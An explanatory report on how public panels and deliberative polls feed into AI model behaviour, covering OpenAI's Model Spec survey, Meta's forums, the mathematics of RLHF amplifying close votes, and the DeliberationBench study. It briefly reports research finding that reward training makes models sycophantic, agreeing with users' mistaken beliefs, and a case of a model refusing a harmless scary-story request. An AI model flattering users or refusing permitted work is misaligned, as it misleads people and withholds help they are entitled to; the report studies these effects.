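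OpenAI compared these rankings with the Model Spec by having its GPT-5 Thinking model read the document and rank the same answers. People agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80 per cent of the time. If that figure refers to pairs of answers, a random ranking would score 50 per cent, and 80 per cent corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.6. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

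The 80 per cent figure measures how often the ranker agreed with people about the answers, not how many people approve of the Spec, which they were never asked to read. The ranker had learned from human preferences in its earlier training, and OpenAI says this probably influenced its interpretation, so it might have agreed with people fairly often whatever document it was applying. OpenAI could test this by having the same model rank the answers without the Spec. If agreement were still 75 per cent, the Spec would account for only 5 of the 80 points.

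OpenAI then used two methods to look for changes to the Spec that would reduce the disagreements. In the first, a model proposed changes and used the ranker to check whether they brought the Spec closer to people's choices. In the second, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as the fact that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method could handle far more responses.

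OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals against safety policy, planned product changes and practical limits. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. It was less likely to accept changes to the Spec's highest-level rules, which users and developers can't override. The public was therefore most likely to influence default behaviour, which users can often change themselves.

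Some of this caution was justified. Participants judged each answer separately, without considering what would happen if a model gave it to millions of people. Someone might reasonably accept one piece of tailored political writing and still object to automated persuasion on a large scale. OpenAI gives this as an example of a risk its survey could not capture, and says more consequential changes would need more deliberation and expert input.

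OpenAI lists several other limits. Its choice of prompts shaped the feedback, and the sample was small and skewed by the English requirement. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research, so its method, like Anthropic's, offers little help with a question that splits people 62 to 38. OpenAI also did not show participants the final proposals and ask whether these reflected what they had meant. That check would be easy to add. Someone who ranked a blunt answer first may have liked its honesty or its brevity, and a rule based on the wrong guess would misrepresent them.

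The survey changed the Model Spec, and earlier pilots had also influenced it. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes studies with about 1,000 people whose early results "directly informed some modifications". The effect on OpenAI's models is less certain. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour it expects within about three months, so the adopted changes have probably influenced training by now. It also publishes tests of how well its models comply with each section. But better training in general could also improve overall compliance, and OpenAI has not isolated the effect of the changes that participants prompted.

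### Meta's Community Forums

Meta began running Community Forums in 2022, and an early one, on harassment in virtual worlds, involved more than 6,000 people in 32 countries. In October 2023 it held a forum in four countries on how chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a full deliberative poll. An advisory committee vetted the briefing and supplied many of the experts. Small groups, run by Stanford's automated moderator, discussed 38 proposals with arguments for and against. Meta chose the four countries, all of which have many Meta users.

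The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people from its opt-in panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. About a third (5,476) were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of these and kept the rest as a comparison group. In the end 1,545 people deliberated, and 1,108 in the comparison group completed both surveys.

Chang and colleagues conclude that the weighted results generalise to each country's population. The weights corrected for traits such as age, gender and education, but not for interest in AI. In the United States, 59.5 per cent of participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar. In the Pew survey that Huang and colleagues cite, conducted seven months earlier, 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT but few had tried it. Use was growing quickly, but the forum probably still had a larger share of users than the population did. The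 effect on the results may have been limited, because users and non-users generally held similar views, and the gaps between them mostly narrowed during the event. Where they differed, non-users tended to be more cautious.

The comparison group has a related weakness. Everyone in it had expressed interest, which makes it a better comparison than a sample of the general public. But only 39 per cent of those invited to the forum attended, while 74 per cent of the comparison group completed the second survey. Giving up a weekend takes much more commitment than answering a survey, so the two groups may have differed before anyone deliberated.

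Broxmeyer (2024) reports in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that some opinions shifted by up to 20.5 per cent. By the end, majorities supported both chatbots that remember past conversations and chatbots that seem human, as long as users know about it. Including that condition makes the proposals easier to accept. In the analysis of opinion mixing, participants also changed position relative to one another instead of all moving together.

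At every forum for which figures are available, more people said after the event than before it that AI had a positive impact on their lives. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) compares ten national samples from forums in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The increase appeared in all ten, ranging from 1.1 points in South Africa to 11.8 in Turkey.

The participants may have had good reasons for this. Many tried a chatbot for the first time between the two surveys in 2023, and some presumably found it useful. But all ten events used Stanford's method and vetted briefings, and Meta was involved in each. If the format or the materials tend to make AI look appealing, the same pattern would appear, and adding more countries would not reveal the cause. The ten figures also compare participants' answers only with their own earlier answers, not with those of the comparison groups.

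At a forum on AI glasses in November 2025, however, participants became more opposed to a feature that a technology company might want. Among the 319 American participants, opposition to glasses that record without being told to rose from 55 to 73 per cent. Support for glasses that record only when the user tells them to rose from 73 to 86 per cent.

At the same event, support for letting people decide for themselves how to use the glasses in public rose by 8.7 points, but much of that increase may have come from people who had previously given no opinion. The share with no opinion fell by 9 points, and the average rating hardly moved.

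That forum also introduced a new form of briefing, a chatbot that drew only on the official briefing materials. Participants could question it before the event, and 56.5 per cent did so. It declined questions that the materials did not cover, which made invented facts less likely but didn't rule them out. This also meant that a participant who noticed an omission could not use the chatbot to fill the gap. The human experts could answer such questions, but only if a small group chose to ask them.

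### Did the forums change a model?

Meta reports specific effects from the 2023 forum, but does not mention training. According to Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, the results guided the company's approach to chatbot memory and the notices that tell users about AI activity. They also helped a team decide to give AI agents a more neutral default style. Meta could have made that change with a system prompt, without fine-tuning a model. Meta also says an earlier forum contributed to "mute assist", a speech-detection tool for virtual worlds.

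The same page shows how the description of a result can become stronger over time. In 2024 Broxmeyer wrote that a majority supported chatbots using past conversations if people knew about it. Two years later Meta called this an "overwhelming consensus". Both descriptions may be accurate, but the second suggests the question was settled. A company selling personalised services would probably want this feature anyway.

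Meta's 2024 forum involved 887 people in five countries. *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* lists findings on personalised and culturally adapted agents but no resulting change.

Most recently, several companies shared a forum in November 2025 where 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for their users. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as partners. Questions that several companies agree on are less likely to favor one company's product, although the companies may all have an interest in people using more AI agents.

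The outside review was also not fully separate from the organisers. Stanford lists the Collective Intelligence Project among the groups that checked the briefing for balance, and the organisation says in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* that it joined Stanford and the companies in convening the public on these questions. It may have reviewed the briefing fairly, but a reviewer with no role in the project would be more convincing.

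Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. They also wanted agents to ask about cultural norms instead of guessing them from a user's location or language. These conclusions are specific enough for a developer to turn into training examples and tests.

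Neither Stanford's account nor Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* names a model or product that changed as a result. Cohere's chief AI officer said the discussions underscored the importance of the company's existing priorities, which doesn't show whether the company changed anything. Stanford has announced another forum for 2026, with more companies taking part.

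## Does training enlarge or shrink a skew in the verdict?

Training can either enlarge or shrink a skew. If a panel is closely divided and a developer trains on its rankings, standard fine-tuning can turn a skew of a few percentage points into a large change in behaviour. If the majority is large, or the panel supplies only a small part of the training data, the same skew may make almost no difference. With written principles, a skew matters only if it decides whether a principle gets onto the list, but the principle then applies to cases the panel never discussed.

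Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and from experiments on small open models. None of the company exercises trained one model on a skewed verdict and another on a corrected one.

### From a vote to a reward gap

Suppose panel members compare two replies to the user who plans to stop a medicine, and a share *p* of them prefer the first. A reward model gives the replies scores *r*₁ and *r*₂. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first reply is 1/(1 + e^(*r*₂ − *r*₁)). Training adjusts the scores until this prediction matches the panel's choices, which happens when

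*r*₁ − *r*₂ = log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]

The odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). At 50 per cent support, the odds are 1 and the reward gap is zero. At 55 per cent, the odds are 1.22 and the gap is 0.20.

The developer then fine-tunes the chatbot to score well without moving too far from the original model. Researchers call this whole recipe reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Let *q* be the share of the time that the chatbot gives the first reply, and *q*₀ the share before fine-tuning. Training looks for the *q* that maximises

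*q*(*r*₁ − *r*₂) − *β*{*q* log(*q*/*q*₀) + (1 − *q*) log[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*₀)]}

The first part rises with the average score. The part in curly brackets, known as the KL divergence, measures how far behaviour has moved from the original, and *β* sets the penalty for moving. (Some papers use *β* for the inverse of this quantity.) Setting the derivative to zero and substituting the reward gap gives

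*q*/(1 − *q*) = *q*₀/(1 − *q*₀) × [*p*/(1 − *p*)]^(1/*β*)

If the original model gave both replies equally often, the final odds are [*p*/(1 − *p*)]^(1/*β*). *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves the equivalent result and extends it to a common method that learns from comparisons without a reward model. It reports that developers typically choose a *β* between 0.01 and 0.1.

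| Panel support for the first reply | Model gives it at *β* = 1 | At *β* = 0.5 | At *β* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | 40% | 12% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 62% | 62% | 73% | 99.3% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% |

At *β* = 0.1, a skew that moves the panel's verdict from 45 to 55 per cent moves the model's behaviour from 12 to 88 per cent. Near an even split, training multiplies a small skew by about 1/*β*.

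The same formula shrinks other skews almost to nothing. If a slanted briefing raises support for a reply from 70 to 80 per cent, a model trained at *β* = 0.1 gives that reply only about 0.02 percentage points more often, because 70 per cent support was already enough to make it give that reply almost every time. Organisers therefore have most reason to worry about skews when the vote is close.

Training also enlarges chance differences between panels in the same way. If the public is evenly divided, more than a third of fairly drawn panels of 100 will split 55–45 or wider. Training on any of those panels at *β* = 0.1 would produce a model that strongly favours one side.

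### When the assumptions fail

The table assumes one prompt, two possible replies, an original model equally likely to give either, and training that continues until no further improvement is possible. Real training can depart from all four assumptions.

A strong lean in the original model mainly moves the tipping point. If the model gave the first reply only 1 per cent of the time, the tipping point would be 61.3 per cent support at *β* = 0.1. Support of 55 per cent on the panel would then make the trained model give that reply just 7 per cent of the time. The imagined panel's 62 per cent would raise the figure to 57 per cent, while an evenly divided panel would leave it at 1 per cent. A skew that moved the verdict from an even split to 62 per cent would therefore still change which reply the chatbot usually gives.

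Stopping training early reduces the amplification without removing it. If training stops halfway, measured in log-odds, panels at 45 and 55 per cent produce models at 27 and 73 per cent.

The reward gap may also be wrong. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, note that real reward models often overfit their training comparisons, and that *β* may then partly correct the scale of the scores. In that case, a low *β* may not amplify a vote as much as the table suggests.

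When there are more than two replies, which ones are included can matter more than a skew in the votes. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a sufficiently flexible reward model ranks replies by their Borda score, a measure from voting theory. If members compare every pair equally often, a reply's score amounts to the average share of people who prefer it to each of the others.

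Suppose the panel considers three replies: explaining the risks and then helping, refusing politely, and refusing curtly. Sixty-two members prefer helping to either refusal, 38 prefer either refusal to helping, and everyone prefers the polite refusal to the curt one.

| Reply | Against explaining | Against the polite refusal | Against the curt refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain, then help | – | 62% | 62% | 62% |
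| Polite refusal | 38% | – | 100% | 69% |
| Curt refusal | 38% | 0% | – | 19% |

The polite refusal gets the highest score, although 62 of the 100 members would rather the chatbot helped. A chatbot trained from an equal start at *β* = 0.1, using a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these figures, would politely refuse about 90 per cent of the time. If members had compared only explaining with the polite refusal, the chatbot would refuse less than 1 per cent of the time. The organiser may have added the curt refusal just for variety.

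Halpern and colleagues describe a partial remedy that gives less weight to replies that closely resemble others, though someone still has to define close resemblance. They also report that many developers record only which reply won a majority. This treats a 62 to 38 split as unanimous, so a skew that moves support for a reply from 49 to 51 per cent reverses the training signal.

### Evidence that minority answers disappear

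Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a trained model virtually ignores a minority view. They point out that if training has no penalty for moving away from the original model, 51 per cent support is enough for the best-scoring model to give the majority's answer every time. Their main concern is the original model's lean, which passes into the trained model even when the reward model is perfect and the penalty's weight, *β*, is 1.

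Xiao and colleagues tested this on two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For random pairs of replies, the original models nearly always gave one reply far more probability than the other. They suspect length is partly responsible, since each additional word makes an exact text less probable. A model's overall tendency to help or refuse depends on thousands of possible wordings, so it may be much less lopsided than these pairs.

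The trained models' preferences also differed from those of their reward models, but on Llama-2-7B the mismatch was smaller at *β* = 0.1 (1.53) than at *β* = 1 (2.23), although the formula might suggest the opposite. A likely explanation is that the researchers divided the rewards by *β* before comparing, so lowering *β* made the reward model's preferences more extreme along with the trained model's. The experiment therefore supports their point about the original model's lean but doesn't measure how much a low *β* amplifies a vote.

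Research on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, provides more direct evidence that training can strengthen a skew. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) wrote prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each prompt they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored the replies with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, the replies that agreed scored higher on average.

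They then had another model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. The researchers did not trace this skew in the reward back to particular raters, and they selected among finished replies instead of retraining the model. But they also found that a model trained by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than its predecessor.

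Amplification also occurs outside language models, and its size varies. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites earlier work in which image classifiers exaggerated the links between gender and activities in their training data. A later study found that the size of such effects depended on the model's capacity, the amount of data and the length of training. A developer who measures amplification in one model therefore can't assume that it will be the same in the next.

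Close divisions, where amplification is greatest, are common. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) examines GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions and answers from different countries. In 56.8 per cent of the question–country pairs, no answer had more than 60 per cent support. When the researchers simply prompted language models to predict the answers in these cases, the models put too much probability on one option. On questions with a clear majority, the methods they compared gave similarly concentrated predictions.

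### Can a model keep the disagreement?

Setting *β* to 1 would remedy this by making the model reproduce the panel's shares, but the same penalty usually applies to everything else the model is learning, so a high *β* would also hold back improvements that nobody disputes. Some disagreement is also error. Slocum and colleagues used a dataset where raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time, and they cite work attributing much of this to random noise. If 38 members of a panel chose a reply because they misread it, the developer would be right to ignore the split.

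Slocum and colleagues therefore divide the penalty into two parts. One part, *β*, keeps the model close to the original, while the other, *α*, rewards variety. The final odds become

[*q*₀/(1 − *q*₀)]^(*β*/*α*) × [*p*/(1 − *p*)]^(1/*α*)

With *α* = 1 and no initial lean, a reply with 62 per cent support appears 62 per cent of the time, whatever the value of *β*. When the researchers tested the method on a small Mistral model, it gave more varied answers with less loss of quality than the usual technique of making each word choice more random. However, it performed best with *α* between the standard setting and 1, so in practice some amplification remained.

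Xiao and colleagues also add a reward for variety. Models trained with their first version sometimes produced nonsense, including one reply that repeated the word "thank" over and over. A second version applied this reward only to text the original model was reasonably likely to produce. It reduced the mismatch with the reward model by 29 per cent on Llama-2-7B and 41 per cent on OPT-1.3B.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for doing two jobs at once. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blames the goal of maximising the average reward, which the penalty only opposes. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that common answers receive less reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also predicts that a low *β* can push a model towards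 a few outputs when the model can't represent the ideal mix. These accounts fit the two-reply formula equally well, because the majority wins every time without the penalty and almost every time with a weak one.

Other methods are meant to preserve disagreement earlier, in the reward model. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes distributional preference learning, which gives each reply a range of scores instead of one, and a framework called PAL, which learns separate rewards for people with different outlooks. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes a way to infer the size of different groups from the comparisons alone, without labels for group membership. That could suit a panel whose members disagree for reasons unrelated to age or education.

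Nash learning, a related method, would make this problem worse. It looks for a policy that no alternative beats in a head-to-head vote. In the three-reply example it would correctly choose to explain, since that reply beats both refusals. But whenever one reply beats all the others, the pure form of the method always gives that reply, whether the majority is 51 or 99 per cent. A skew that raised support for a reply from 45 to 55 per cent would then move the model from never giving that reply to always giving it.

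How developers handle disagreement among raters can affect a model as much as who the raters are. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) used 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people and varied both. Technical choices had the stronger effects. Preserving disagreement reduced toxic output 53 per cent more than majority voting did, and a five-point scale reduced it 22 per cent more than a yes-or-no rating did. This suggests that data processing can remove much of a carefully recruited panel's influence, although less toxic output is not necessarily closer to what raters wanted.

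*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reports that few papers have tried to make a model's answers follow a measured distribution of human values. This may be the wrong goal for a rule of conduct. A chatbot that withheld help from a random 38 per cent of users would treat identical people differently, which no panel member asked for.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates this distributional aim from two others. An "Overton" model presents the range of reasonable views, and a "steerable" model adapts to a chosen perspective. An Overton reply could explain the risks and add that many people would want a doctor's opinion first. That reply could be the same whether 45 or 55 per cent of the panel favoured helping, so a small skew would have no effect. But the chatbot must still either help or not, and a summary of opinions doesn't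 determine which it should do.

None of these methods corrects the verdict itself. If recruitment turned an even split into 62.5 per cent support, a model that preserved the panel's views exactly would still overstate support by 12.5 points.

### How a cut-off treats a small difference

The exponent does not at first apply to written principles, because members vote on statements and the developer keeps those with enough support. Suppose the cut-off is 60 per cent, and 55 per cent of the public would support "Help the user after explaining the risks." A panel of 100 would approve the principle by luck about 18 per cent of the time. A briefing that raised support by 8 percentage points would increase that chance to about 77 per cent. Averaging the results of 25 panels would remove most of the luck, so the principle would almost always pass with the briefing and almost always fail without it.

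Most principles would be unaffected. If support for 40 draft principles were spread evenly between 40 and 80 per cent, a 4-point skew in favour of all of them would add only about four to the list.

Training can then make the result more extreme. In Anthropic's original method, a model judges replies by the principles, and how often it picks a given reply replaces the panel's vote share in the formula. If that model picks the reply that helps in 80 per cent of comparisons, training to completion at *β* = 0.1 makes the chatbot help almost always, even though the principle barely passed.

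Developers could choose the list by a different rule. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compared several rules on Americans' opinions about protests. Each participant had voted on only a few opinions, so a model estimated the missing votes. On the two most divisive questions, choosing the most popular opinions represented people about as well as choosing at random, or worse, because the popular opinions tended to be similar and appealed to the same people.

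Rules based on "justified representation" did better when the list was very short. Under this standard, if *n* people choose *k* statements, then for every group of at least *n*/*k* people who all approve some common statement, the final list must include a statement that at least one of them approves. For a panel of 100 choosing five principles, the threshold is 20 people. The 38 members who want the assistant to withhold help would qualify, and would still qualify if a skew changed their number to 30 or 50.

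The rule thus makes inclusion in the list less sensitive to a skew, but the list may then contain instructions for the chatbot both to help and to withhold help. Halpern and colleagues note that someone must still use discretion to resolve such conflicts. If the developer's staff do so, the company decides the closely contested question that the panel was meant to settle.

### Cases the panel never discussed

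A principle can enlarge a skew by spreading it to new situations. Suppose a panel discussed antidepressants and, after a one-sided briefing, adopted "Tell users to see a doctor before helping them stop a medicine" by a narrow margin. The developer tests the chatbot on 1,000 medical questions, of which 40 are about stopping antidepressants and 260 are about stopping other medicines, such as hay fever tablets and painkillers. If the principle changes 70 per cent of the replies it covers, it changes 210 replies, of which only 28 are about antidepressants.

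Changing "a medicine" to "an antidepressant" would have avoided most of this. Members may not have noticed the difference, because everyone in the room had antidepressants in mind.

In Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution, a principle favouring the "least scary" response apparently led a model to decline a request for a scary story. But the experiment compared two whole lists of principles, so it can't isolate the effect of a single phrase. Researchers could test this directly by training several models on constitutions that differ in one principle, then asking them about topics the panel did and did not discuss. Repeating each training run would show how much the models differ by chance.

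Rankings also influence cases that people did not see. Halpern and colleagues distinguish generalisation to new replies, new prompts and people who never took part. Reviewers can read a badly worded principle and object to it, but nobody can read the rule that a reward model has learned from rankings. The model may have learned to favour warnings, long answers or the word "doctor", and each would produce different behaviour on a question about vitamins.

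### What weakens a skew

Other training data can dilute a panel's influence. If the panel supplies a share *w* of the comparisons on a question and the remaining raters are evenly divided, the skew that reaches the reward model is *w* times the panel's skew. Near an even split, fine-tuning multiplies that skew by about 1/*β*, so the final skew is roughly *w*/*β* times the panel's.

If the panel supplies a tenth of the comparisons and *β* is 0.1, dilution by the other raters and amplification by training nearly cancel. Suppose the other raters are evenly split and recruitment raises the panel's support from 50 to 62.5 per cent. Support in the combined data would rise to only 51.25 per cent, but the trained model would give the reply 62.2 per cent of the time. If the panel supplied a hundredth of the comparisons, the model would give it about 51 per cent of the time. If the other raters were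 80 per cent in favour, neither the panel's skew nor the panel itself would make a visible difference.

Earlier training also matters. *Value Drifts* (2025) traces how a model's stances on value-laden questions change across training stages. Imitating example answers largely set those stances, and later training on widely used preference datasets barely changed them because the preferred and rejected replies expressed similar values. When the researchers built datasets with a clear contrast in values, preference training could override the earlier stances. A panel would provide that kind of contrast if it chose between helping and withholding help. If it instead chose between two helpful replies with different tones, its choices probably wouldn't change the model's values much, skewed or not.

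A reward model may also fail to learn what the panel wanted. It scores every prompt with the same parameters, so fitting one set of comparisons can worsen the fit to another. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem showing that a simple reward model can rank two replies in the wrong order even when every rater agrees. Such an error could remove a skew, but only by losing the panel's verdict as well.

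Company review is more selective. It works best against skews that the reviewers have no reason to like. Suppose ten proposed rules won their majorities only because of skews, five in the direction the company prefers and five in the other. If staff adopt four of the first five and one of the second, they halve the number of skewed rules, but four of the five that remain now lean the way the company prefers.

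A vague principle weakens a skew because it changes the model's behaviour little. A chatbot that is already polite will answer most questions the same way, guided by its existing habits, whether "Be careful and respectful" passes with 61 per cent or fails with 59. Imperfect rule-following also weakens a skew. If a model applies an unjustified principle in only half of the relevant cases, the principle does half the damage. Training the model to follow principles more reliably would therefore increase the damage.

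### Which route suits which distortion?

Private rankings are the best protection against a facilitator's influence, provided that tables with different facilitators rank the same prompts. The facilitators' leans then partly cancel before training begins. If each table ranked its own prompts to save time, the comparisons on each prompt would reflect a single facilitator's influence. Even with shared prompts, training can enlarge a small error. The typical 2.9-point error from twelve facilitators in the earlier example would move an evenly divided model to 76 per cent at *β* = 0.1 if the developer trained only on the panel's rankings.

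A facilitator has more power when a panel produces written principles, because someone has to summarize what the participants said. A phrase that one facilitator chose could end up in the rule that the model applies to millions of conversations. Staff who later rewrite the rule may happen to remove the phrase, but they cannot know that it came from the facilitator.

A slanted briefing pushes every table in the same direction, so the tables' errors don't cancel out. Rankings enlarge the effect when the vote is close and nearly erase it when the majority is large. Principles spread it more widely, since a fact about one drug can become a rule about all of them. The third route, an amendment to a company document, is the most likely to catch the slant if reviewers know the subject and ask for the reasons behind the rule. It helps little if the same company wrote the briefing, because reviewers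 will probably find the briefing's assumptions natural.

Rankings may enlarge the distortion from framing more than any other. Members can rank only the replies they receive, and in the example above, adding a curt refusal to the set reversed the outcome. Members who write principles instead can include an option the organiser forgot, but if they only list refusals or permissions, staff still decide the unlisted cases.

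Recruitment bias passes through all three routes, but its effect depends on whether people are under-represented or missing altogether. Rankings enlarge an imbalance on close questions, but they also record each person's choices, so a developer that knows which groups are under-represented can reweight those choices. A consensus formula like Anthropic's is less sensitive to the number of people on each side.

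That protection depends on both sides being on the panel. If nobody who opposes the principle accepted the invitation, the formula will show near-unanimous support. Reviewers will see no minority to ask about, and a training method designed to preserve disagreement will receive data that contains none.

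## What changes when the verdict reaches millions of users instead of a legislature?

Parliaments and voters can change or reject a panel's recommendation before it becomes law. A developer can train a model on a panel's recommendation without public debate, and the model may then apply it in every relevant conversation. Company review, user settings, competition and later retraining offer some protection, but they work poorly against a bias that users can't see.

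### How Ireland handled its assembly's verdict

The Irish abortion case shows how much can happen to a recommendation before it becomes law. Article 40.3.3 of the constitution, which voters added in 1983, had made abortion illegal unless the pregnancy threatened the woman's life. The Citizens' Assembly voted to replace or amend it. The Journal reports that members voted to reword a further ballot to mention the rights of the pregnant woman, and that 57 per cent then wanted the constitution to authorise parliament to legislate. The assembly made its recommendation in June 2017, according to a debate record from the Oireachtas (2018), Ireland's parliament.

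An all-party committee then took its own legal and medical evidence (Oireachtas, *Article 40.3.3 should be repealed simpliciter*, 2017). It agreed with the assembly on some points and overruled it on others.

| Question | Citizens' Assembly | Parliamentary committee |
|---|---|---|
| Article 40.3.3 | Replace it with a power to legislate | Delete it |
| Abortion without restriction up to 12 weeks | Yes | Yes |
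| Abortion for socio-economic reasons up to 22 weeks | Yes | No |
| Abortion for a significant but non-fatal abnormality | Yes | No |

The committee backed deletion by 14 votes to 6, according to The Journal's *Committee recommends legal abortion up to 12 weeks of pregnancy without restriction*. The University Times reports that three members refused to sign the final report and wrote their own, defending the existing ban. The referendum text explicitly gave parliament the power to legislate, which was closer to the assembly's version than to the committee's. In May 2018, 66.4 per cent of voters approved it.

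Voters can also reject a panel's recommendation. An earlier Irish body, the Constitutional Convention, recommended lowering the minimum age for the president, and in 2015 voters rejected the change by 73 to 27 per cent.

Nobody knows whether these stages corrected any distortion in the assembly's verdict. The committee may have dropped the socio-economic ground because of the evidence or because its members feared voters. But most people in the later stages had not attended the assembly, so its facilitators and briefings could not have swayed them directly. They also argued in public, and anyone who disagreed could see what had changed and campaign against it.

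### Which checks remain inside a company

A company's decision can affect far more people than an Irish law, and much sooner. Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If one in 10,000 of them mentioned a plan to stop taking a medicine each week, that would be 90,000 conversations. If training amplified a small skew in a close vote, so that the chatbot explained and then helped 88 per cent of the time instead of 12, about 68,000 replies a week would be different. Over the eleven months between the Irish assembly's recommendation and the referendum, the total would be more than three million.

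Company staff may catch the skew first, but they often share the developer's assumptions, and outsiders usually can't read the arguments the staff considered or learn how many objected.

User settings and rival products help people mainly when a chatbot refuses a request. Someone who is refused knows it and can rephrase the request, change a setting or open another chatbot, but someone who needed a warning and didn't get one has no reason to try. These options therefore work better against a panel that was too cautious than against one that was too permissive, and competition for users may push every developer in the permissive direction.

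Several competing companies also shared the 2025 forum on AI agents, so a skew in that forum's results could reach all their products at once.

Later revision is the one check that may work better in a company than in a legislature. Ireland kept its 1983 article for 35 years, whereas a developer can retrain a model in months. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and a skewed training target is harder to notice than a bad law, which has a published text and identifiable victims. The skew appears as small differences between private conversations, each of which may look reasonable.

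### DeliberationBench

A model trained on a panel's verdict may also change what its users think. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a way to judge whether such influence is acceptable. It compares how people's opinions change after a conversation with a chatbot with how opinions changed after a deliberative poll on the same questions. The benchmark draws on four American polls run by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab.

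| Poll | US participants | Subject | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| America in One Room, 2019 | 523 | Taxes and benefits | 9 |
| America in One Room, 2021 | 962 | Climate and energy | 12 |
| America in One Room, 2022 | 582 | Voting and elections | 8 |
| Meta Community Forum, 2023 | 393 | Chatbots | 36 |

Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 Americans through the online platform Prolific. They randomly assigned each person to one of twelve topics and one of six models: Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Scout. Three-quarters of participants discussed their topic with the model. The rest talked to it about travel, so the researchers could separate the effect of discussing a policy from the effect of chatting with an AI. Everyone rated the proposals on their topic from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation. The researchers gave the models almost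 no instructions, to test their ordinary behaviour.

People who discussed the policies sent an average of 6.6 messages over ten minutes, and about 44 per cent said the conversation had changed their views. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot proposals. Some of that movement is noise, since people rarely give identical answers twice, but it was significantly larger than in the control group.

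Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the conversations. The association was statistically significant for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). Hewitt and colleagues found no such association among people who had talked about travel. However, that group was a third as large, so its averages were about 1.7 times as noisy, and the noise could have hidden a weak association.

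The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls but was essentially unchanged after the conversations with models. The overall spread of opinion fell by 0.13 in the polls but rose by about 0.1 after the conversations, although the rise was not significantly larger than in the control group (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell people what they want to hear more often than opponents in a discussion group would, but did not test this.

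The six models had similar effects, even though participants rated some as much more accurate and enjoyable than others. Only one of the twelve topics showed a significant difference between models, and there would be about an 11 per cent chance of at least one result that strong even if the models were identical. This suggests that switching to a rival would do little to escape a model's influence. However, the test could have missed small differences, because only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the margin of error for the difference between two models on one proposal would be about plus or minus 0.6 points. None of the models is known to have learned from a panel's verdict on these topics, so the experiment also can't show how far apart two models would be if only one had.

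### What if the polls themselves were skewed?

Hewitt and colleagues argue that a chatbot's influence on people's views is more desirable, other things being equal, if it resembles the influence of a deliberative poll. They reason that people who disagree about whether a chatbot should make anyone more or less favourable to a wealth tax may still agree on a fair way of changing minds. Participants in a deliberative poll hear from opponents and competing experts, so they have a better chance of changing their views for reasons they accept. A developer can compare its model with the poll without deciding which policies are right.

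This standard assumes that the polls moved people for good reasons, which is easy to overlook because it lets a company avoid grading its users' politics. Suppose accurate information alone would have lowered support for a proposal by 3 points, but the briefing's slant raised it by 8, so the poll showed a 5-point rise. A chatbot that simply informed people would then be classed as a bad influence because it lowered support, while one that shared the briefing's slant would be classed as a good influence.

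The association in the experiment could arise in the same way. The people who write briefings and the companies that train models both rely heavily on published expert opinion, so both may lean towards it. That might be good, since experts are often right, but it would make the agreement between polls and chatbots weak evidence that either is fair.

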